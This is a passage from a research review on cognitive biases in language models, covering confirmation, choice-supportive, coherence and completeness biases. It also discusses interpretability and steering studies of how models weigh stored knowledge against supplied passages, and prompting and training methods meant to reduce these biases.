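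| Model | Accuracy | Unevenness: shared names | Unevenness: levels of detail | Unevenness: viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 26.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44.3% | 24.3 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4% | 20.5 | 25.9 | 33.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.1% | 31.9 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.7% | 39.8 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4% | 27.7 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
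| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 |

Yang and colleagues report that more capable models were more accurate but did not consistently use their sources more evenly. Their example is the shared-names score, which was 31.9 for gpt-oss-120b and 39.8 for gpt-oss-20b, but a lower score means more even use, so the larger model did better. Within the gpt-oss and Llama families, the larger model did better in five of the six comparisons. The exception was levels of detail in the gpt-oss models, where the difference was two points.

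Comparisons between families support the claim better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most even model on shared names, but despite its higher accuracy, it was less even than Llama 3.1 70B on viewpoints. No model came close to zero on any task.

Uneven use of sources differs from all three biases. The researchers didn't record what the models believed beforehand, and the passages didn't differ systematically in coherence or completeness. Much of the unevenness came from the position of the passages. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries about shared names, the first passage supplied 69.0% of the total contribution, even though each question had about three passages.

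### Models from 2026 that search for themselves

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested several of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The models chose what to search for and which results to open, as Wason's students chose which numbers to try. Xiao and Yu built small collections of documents about invented people and events so that the models again couldn't rely on memory.

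One question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. The correct answer is Dagny Vantiel, but in half of the trials being compared, the user adds a wrong suggestion: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The collection holds documents for both names, and the model can make up to eight searches or document requests before it answers. The table shows how many percentage points each of three measures fell when the user added a wrong suggestion, with about 200 questions per model.

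| Model | Correct answers | Found a document for the right name | Opened such a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
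| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |

Of the four Claude models, only the smallest, Haiku 4.5, showed a detectable loss of accuracy. In the GPT-5.6 family, the faster Luna and the more capable Sol lost about the same amount.

The losses also arose at different stages. The GPT-5.6 models usually failed to find the opposing evidence. In the 66 trials where Sol opened a document supporting the right name, it never adopted the wrong one, so its problem was with searching rather than weighing evidence. The search tool may be part of the cause, because it matches keywords and a query containing "Maren Corvane" will mostly return documents that mention her. GLM-5, Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually found and opened the opposing evidence but still answered wrongly more often. MiniMax adopted the wrong name in 45% of the trials where it had opened a document supporting the right one.

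These results come closer to current practice than the two-passage experiments, but they are weaker evidence of confirmation bias because the belief came from the user. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that a model might follow the suggestion out of trust in the user or sycophancy. When they asked the models to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Those hypotheses were only guesses, because the models had no information yet about the invented people. A firmly held belief might have more influence.

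Xiao and Yu also compared the effect of document order with and without searching. When they put all the evidence in the prompt, changing which document came first had no detectable effect in nine of ten models, while the tenth, Qwen3-Next, adopted the wrong answer 7.5 points more often. When the models had to search, putting the wrong document first on the results page had detectable effects of 7.6 to 66 points in nine models. The large order effects that Xie and colleagues found in 2023 therefore don't necessarily hold for newer models that receive all their evidence at once. The two versions differ in more than the need to search, though, because the search results show only the first nine words of each document.

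### Newer models that have already answered

Only two studies on newer models are relevant to choice-supportive bias, and neither hides the model's answer. Jeripity Venkata had five models answer a question, then showed each model its own answer followed by a sentence contradicting it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the contradicting sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 followed it 84.0% of the time. Both rates were about 14 points lower than when the model hadn't answered first.

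Choice-supportive bias predicts a drop like this. But the second prompt also stated that a new source disagreed, which might have made the models more suspicious. The sentences were also false, so a model that became more careful would have been right to keep its answer. All five models, which also included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, resisted more when the subject was more popular, which sound reasoning would also predict. The odds of following the sentence fell by about 31% to 40% with each one-unit increase in log popularity.

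In the other study, Xiao and Yu tested whether models persist with an unproductive line of search. They gave the models a record of ten unproductive searches. Compared with an equally long record of irrelevant searches, the unproductive record made eight of nine models less likely to change direction, by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next and by 3.6 to 17.4 points in the other seven. In a separate comparison, describing the earlier work as the model's own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference.

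In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the effect of a visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. The two results can both be right, because the other one concerns a record of searches rather than an answer. Together they suggest that a model's bias toward its own answer may not extend to its own earlier work.

### How far each result extends

The evidence covers some biases much better than others. The table lists the tests that come closest to measuring each one.

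| Bias | Families | Sizes | Newest models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias, model's own belief | GPT, PaLM, Gemini, Llama, Vicuna, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek | 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and closed models | GPT-5.1, Gemma 4 | Qwen3-32B in both modes, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1-8B |
| Choice-supportive bias, first answer hidden or shown | Gemma, GPT | 12 and 27 billion, and closed models | Gemma 3, GPT-4o, o1-preview | o1-preview, choices only |
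| Coherence bias, written passages compared with swapped names | GPT, PaLM, Qwen, Llama, Vicuna | 7 to 70 billion, and closed models | Models of 2023 | None |
| Completeness bias, whole passages compared with truncated ones | GPT, Llama | 13 billion, and one closed model | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 | None |
| Treating a partial list as complete | Qwen, Claude, Gemma | 9 and 12 billion, and one closed model | Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma-4-12B | No comparison of reasoning modes |

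Confirmation bias has been tested most widely, but the tests measure it in different ways, so there is no agreed measure of its size to track from 2023 to 2026. For models released since mid-2026, the only relevant results come from tests in which the user suggests an answer or the model states its own guess in a search task. These results don't show how Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 would weigh two passages when the model already has a firm answer of its own.

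More recent work on coherence covers newer models but doesn't isolate the coherence bias. De Langis and colleagues included two reasoning models but tested only whether models recognise incoherence. Hu and colleagues' experiment didn't separate the effect of coherence from that of the posts' content.

Completeness bias has the narrowest evidence of the three. Li and colleagues' conflict test on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B didn't compare whole passages with truncated ones. No published study appears to have made that comparison on reasoning models or on any model released since mid-2026. The results for extended thinking don't address completeness bias, because they concern whether a model gives up a conclusion when a rule fails, and a truncated passage breaks no rule that the model could check.

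## What produces these preferences, and what reduces them?

Much of the evidence so far correlates a model's choices with features of the text, such as its similarity to the question. This doesn't identify the cause. Editing the text is more informative. If adding a sentence to a web page changes the model's answer, the sentence caused the change, but the experiment doesn't show what happened inside the model.

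To find that out, researchers alter the network while keeping the text it reads the same. If switching off one component changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that component influences the choice. But it may not be the source of the preference, and the preference may still be reasonable. Researchers can also train a model further to learn whether a preference can change and which examples change it. But training can remove a preference without undoing whatever produced it.

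### How a stored answer and a passage compete

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each word, called the internal state, and each layer adds to these numbers. Feed-forward blocks work on one word at a time and supply much of the model's stored knowledge, while attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. The model produces its answer from the state at the last word of the prompt, so both the answer stored in the model and the answer in the passage have to reach that position.

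Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the two routes in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1,200 attention heads, and in GPT-J. A typical prompt stated that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital of France. They used only capitals that the model knew, and worked in four steps:

1. They switched off components in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Feed-forward blocks mattered most in the early layers. In the middle and late layers, the attention that carried information to the last word mattered most.
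2. They stopped the last word from drawing on chosen parts of the prompt. When the model had answered "Paris", cutting off "Rome" made that answer more probable, while cutting off the "France" in the false sentence made it less probable. The model was apparently recalling Paris from the word "France" and copying Rome from the false sentence.
3. They measured each head's influence. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a version with a meaningless placeholder instead of "Rome". They then reran the original prompt with just one head's output taken from the placeholder version.
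4. They switched off the heads that most favoured the answer they didn't want.

The score in the third step is:

influence = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] normally − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] with that head's output replaced

Jin and colleagues call an attention head a context head if it promotes the passage's answer and a memory head if it promotes the stored answer. Averaged over eight models, switching off context heads increased answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off memory heads increased answers that followed the false sentence from 50.3% to 88.8%. Instructions were much less reliable than switching off heads in these old models. GPT-2 XL answered from memory 59.2% of the time without an instruction, but only 12.5% of the time when instructed to.

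The heads that Jin and colleagues found with capital cities had less influence on other facts. Pruning them raised GPT-2 XL's use of memory by 38.7 percentage points on capitals, but by only 13.7 on a dataset about countries and 11.6 on one about continents. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether pruning damaged the models' other abilities.

One of their tests resembles the two-sided experiments on confirmation bias. When the prompt stated both the true capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true one 97.6% of the time. It copied the answer from the supporting sentence instead of recalling it from the country's name. A passage that agrees with the model's memory may therefore influence it partly by making the same answer easier to find. The test doesn't show why the model copied from that sentence and not the false one. The cause could be stored knowledge or the order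 of the prompt, since the supporting sentence came first.

### Heads that change their role

Jin and colleagues located attention heads using single false sentences. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* tested whether heads keep their roles when the contradiction is a persuasive paragraph. In Gemma-2b, a small open model, it examined the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false capital after a single false sentence. After a false paragraph, removing either of two of these heads lowered that probability, by 0.17 for one and 0.13 for the other. A head's role therefore depends on the text, and a label such as "context head" may hold only for the prompts used to identify the head.

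The effects of removing several heads also aren't additive. After a false paragraph, Gemma gave the correct capital a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each removal changes the input to later heads, so a head that was harmful at first may be useful once others are off.

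The researchers' method, Just Run Twice (JuICE), addresses both problems. It uses only heads that have the desired effect, or at least not the opposite effect, in every type of conflict, and it needs only four examples to find them. The model first runs normally while the program saves those heads' outputs. On a second run, the program adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, so its changes don't depend on one another. The table shows the average share of correct answers on six sets of facts, where any contradicting text was false.

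| Model | Method | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2b | Jin and colleagues' pruning | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-2b | JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama2-7B | None | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama2-7B | Jin and colleagues' pruning | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama2-7B | JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

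The models still had the right answers available after reading a false paragraph, but they hardly ever gave them. JuICE doesn't detect that the paragraph is false. A developer chooses beforehand whether it favours the model's memory or the context. When set to favour context, it raised Llama2-7B's average score from 34.9% to 66.6% on five datasets that count the context's answer as correct.

The two studies found opposite results on whether a fluent paragraph is more persuasive than a bare sentence. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts*, Llama2-7B gave the true capital 22.3% of the time after a false sentence and never after a false paragraph. In Jin and colleagues' study, the same model gave it 46.3% of the time after a false sentence and 95.5% after a document GPT-3.5 had written making the same false claim. The prompts may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues asked a question, whereas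 the later study had the model complete a sentence that repeated the wording of the false statement, which encourages copying. Either way, the effect reversed between two similar experiments, so it probably depends on more than coherence.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts* also includes a mathematical account of how one head could serve both sources. It uses a tiny network with two layers and one head in each. Training gives the second head two habits: copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and recalling the fact that belongs to a subject. When a prompt triggers both, the network recalls the fact if:

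exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly the head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject, respectively. C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the recalled fact. If the inequality is reversed, the network copies. Training determines these strengths, so a fact that appeared often in training should be harder to displace, as Xie and colleagues found for popular subjects. The inequality has no term for whether the passage is true, coherent or complete. Large models are far more complicated, but the example shows that copying and recall, which are both useful, can conflict without any tendency to defend a belief.

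### One direction for several kinds of conflict

Steering is a simpler intervention that doesn't change the heads. It adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state as it runs, pushing that state in a chosen direction. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for one direction that would shift a model between relying on memory and relying on context across many tasks.

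They ran each question with and without a contradicting passage and averaged the internal states at the last word of the prompt. They picked the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions, and subtracted one from the other:

v = average state without the passage − average state with the passage

new state = old state + α × v

A positive α pushes the model towards its stored answer and a negative one towards the passage. The table shows the results on NQ-Swap, a set of passages with swapped names. The shares don't add up to 100% because some responses contained both answers or neither.

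| Model | Stored answer: before | Stored answer: steered to memory | Passage's answer: before | Passage's answer: steered to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 60.2% |

The direction from NQ-Swap also worked on other datasets, but unevenly. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of stored answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on the false paragraphs from *Taming Knowledge Conflicts*. On CounterFact, a set of altered facts about people and companies, the share rose only from 35.7% to 38.9%, and steering towards context had almost no effect. When a passage placed Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, the model kept answering "Africa" even under strong steering. In another case, strong steering made a model write that the context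 pointed to Dido while "the parametric answer is Billy Idol".

Part of the effect may have little to do with conflict. Lou and colleagues built two comparison directions in the same way, one from passages that supported the right answer and one from irrelevant passages. On the false paragraphs, the conflict direction raised the share of stored answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, but the irrelevant-passage direction also raised it to 74.0%. Most of that gain came from the difference between having text and having none. On MemoTrap, which asks a model to end a familiar saying with an unexpected word, the conflict direction had about twice the effect of the irrelevant-passage one. So the conflict direction seems to capture something about conflict, mixed with a more general response to supplied text.

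Steering towards memory also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict. On questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage, accuracy fell from 100% to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset. A direction that only increased trust in memory shouldn't have this effect.

### Following the context more is not the same as less bias

Lou and colleagues then steered models towards context on more realistic tasks. The largest gain for Llama-3.1-8B was on RGB, from 62% to 82%. But RGB gives the model deliberately false passages and counts its answers as correct when they repeat the false claims. In the researchers' examples of success, steering changes the model's answer for the winner of the 2018 World Cup from France to Germany, and for the winner of the 2020 US presidential election from Joe Biden to Donald Trump.

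CRAG is a better test of whether steering makes answers more accurate, because its web passages may be useful, outdated or only partly relevant. Steering improved accuracy there by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points across the four models. Jin and colleagues' pruning had a somewhat larger effect on Natural Questions with retrieved passages, improving the rate of correct answers by 6.2% on average. They ensured that every question came with at least one relevant passage, so relying more on the context was usually a good strategy.

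Neither result implies that the models weighed evidence more fairly. In the earlier example about *The Cardinal*, a biased model gives the agreeing passage a factor of 9 and the opposing one only 3, so it ends at odds of 12 to 1 for Ransohoff instead of 4 to 1. If steering doubled the influence of the whole context, it would square both factors. The odds would become 4 × 81 / 9, or 36 to 1, and the model's confidence would rise from 92% to 97%, further from the correct 80%. Steering the model to ignore the context would restore 80%, but it would then also ignore the Preminger passage when that was the only evidence.

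The studies of models' internals therefore explain the general choice between memory and context better than they explain any of the three biases. Correcting confirmation bias would require changing how much weight the model gives passages that agree with its memory relative to those that oppose it, and only Jin and colleagues' two-sentence test examined a model given both kinds. None of the three studies compared whole passages with truncated ones, or coherent passages with incoherent ones that gave the same support. The balance between memory and context also can't explain the preference for generated passages, because Tan and colleagues still found that preference when the model's stored answer matched neither passage.

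### Looking for evidence that could disprove a guess

A model can also end up with one-sided evidence because that is all it looked for. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with a version of Wason's number task. A model sees three numbers, such as −9, 55 and −71, and has to discover a hidden rule that they obey. In each of up to 45 rounds, it guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they obey the hidden rule. The first three numbers always fit several rules. In this example, all three are odd and the middle one is the largest.

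The researchers measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of tests that didn't fit the model's current guess by the number that did. If the guess is "all odd", 3, 5, 7 fits and 2, 4, 6 doesn't. In Wason's original experiment, this ratio averaged 1.79 for students whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong. The models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them mostly proposed numbers that fitted their guess.

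A low ratio isn't always a fault. If the true rule is that the middle number is the largest and all three are odd, then 3, 5, 7 fits the guess "all odd" but fails the rule, which shows that the guess is too broad. Klayman and Ha made this objection to Wason's interpretation in 1987. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, which makes it more useful to test numbers that don't fit the guess.

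The researchers tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. "Think-in-Opposites" is an instruction to pick a property of the model's last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. "Dual-Goal" is an instruction to find two complementary rules, called DAX and MED, so that a set that breaks one rule is an example of the other rather than a failure. The study covers eleven combinations of model and mode, with 80 games each. The table gives separate averages for models that reasoned in writing before replying and models that didn't.

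| Models | Measure | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with written reasoning | Found the rule | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Six with written reasoning | Guess-breaking tests per fitting test | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Five without | Found the rule | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Five without | Guess-breaking tests per fitting test | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Jhaveri and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the results for models with written reasoning. Dual-Goal made three of the other five models worse.

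Both prompts influence which tests the model proposes, so a higher ratio partly reflects the model following instructions. The higher success rate is more meaningful, but changes in the ratio don't fully explain it. With Think-in-Opposites, the success rate of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. Written reasoning itself raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% but lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14. Extended thinking had nearly closed the same model's bias gap in *DERELAB*, so a model may get better at giving up a defeated conclusion without becoming more inclined to look for evidence against it.

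Jhaveri and colleagues say they study how a model selects evidence, not how it interprets it. A model can be poor at the first and good at the second. When users in Xiao and Yu's study suggested a wrong name, GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to find the opposing document but never adopted the wrong name after opening one. A prompt that improves the search could help such a model a great deal, but it might not help a model that receives passages on both sides and discounts one. Jhaveri and colleagues didn't test that case.

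The researchers also trained Qwen3 models to propose such tests without the special prompt, using responses the models had given with Think-in-Opposites. The training also helped on a task about working out which objects activate a machine, though less than a prompt written for that task did. On difficult mathematics problems from AIME 2025, with up to five retries after a wrong answer, the trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 60%, compared with 33% for the original. The 32-billion-parameter model's gain, from 73% to 80%, could have been due to chance.

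In the mathematics test, the model was told its answer was wrong only when it was. Training that makes a model more likely to revise its answers would look good there even if it also made the model abandon correct answers after mistaken criticism. The number task has the same limitation, because its feedback is always true. Testing whether training makes the model abandon correct answers would require telling the trained model that some of its correct answers were wrong.

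### Training a model to treat both options alike

In their follow-up paper, Zhuang and colleagues try to reduce choice-supportive bias directly. They use a method called reasoning dependency generation to create training examples that separate an option's features from whether the model chose it. In 2,000 examples, the model evaluates the same features once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one. Another 500 examples contain questions about the supplied facts, including which features belong to which option.

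They repeated their earlier test of how favourably a model describes neutral features, scored from −5 to 5. The table shows the average score for the chosen option, then for the rejected one.

| Model | Before | Asked to reason step by step | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.76 / −2.54 | 0.35 / −0.42 | 0.13 / −0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 2.30 / −3.00 | 0.65 / −0.78 | 0.08 / −0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.23 / −0.23 | 0.00 / −0.01 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
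| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.07 / −3.30 | −0.02 / −0.01 | 0.11 / −0.17 |

Training nearly eliminated the gap in all four models. But asking the models to reason step by step also removed most of it, and for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 this worked slightly better than training. Since the training examples closely resemble the test, the models may have learned to describe features neutrally in this kind of task without becoming less biased toward their choices elsewhere.

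The memory test results are another reason for caution, because training spread GPT-4o-mini's mistakes more evenly without making them less frequent. Before training, the model assigned good features to the right option 66.1% of the time if it had chosen that option and 34.0% if it had rejected it. Afterwards the figures were 46.6% and 53.4%. The gap shrank and slightly reversed, but average accuracy stayed at about 50%, even though the full list of features was still in the context. A model that read the list properly would also have no gap, because it would be right about both options.

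The two parts of the training also affected the two tests differently. Training on the paired examples alone cut GPT-4o-mini's gap in the descriptions from 4.30 to 0.43, but it slightly widened the gap on good features in the memory test, from 32 to 36 percentage points. Favourable descriptions and misattributed features may therefore have different causes, although Zhuang and colleagues treat both as choice-supportive bias.

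Zhuang and colleagues added new features to the memory test as distractors, but they calculated the improvement from the original features alone, so it doesn't measure whether the trained models would accept false information more readily. They also didn't test whether training makes a model more willing to change an answer it can see. Hiding the answer makes a model more willing to change it without any training, but in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment it also left Gemma too easily swayed by opposing advice.
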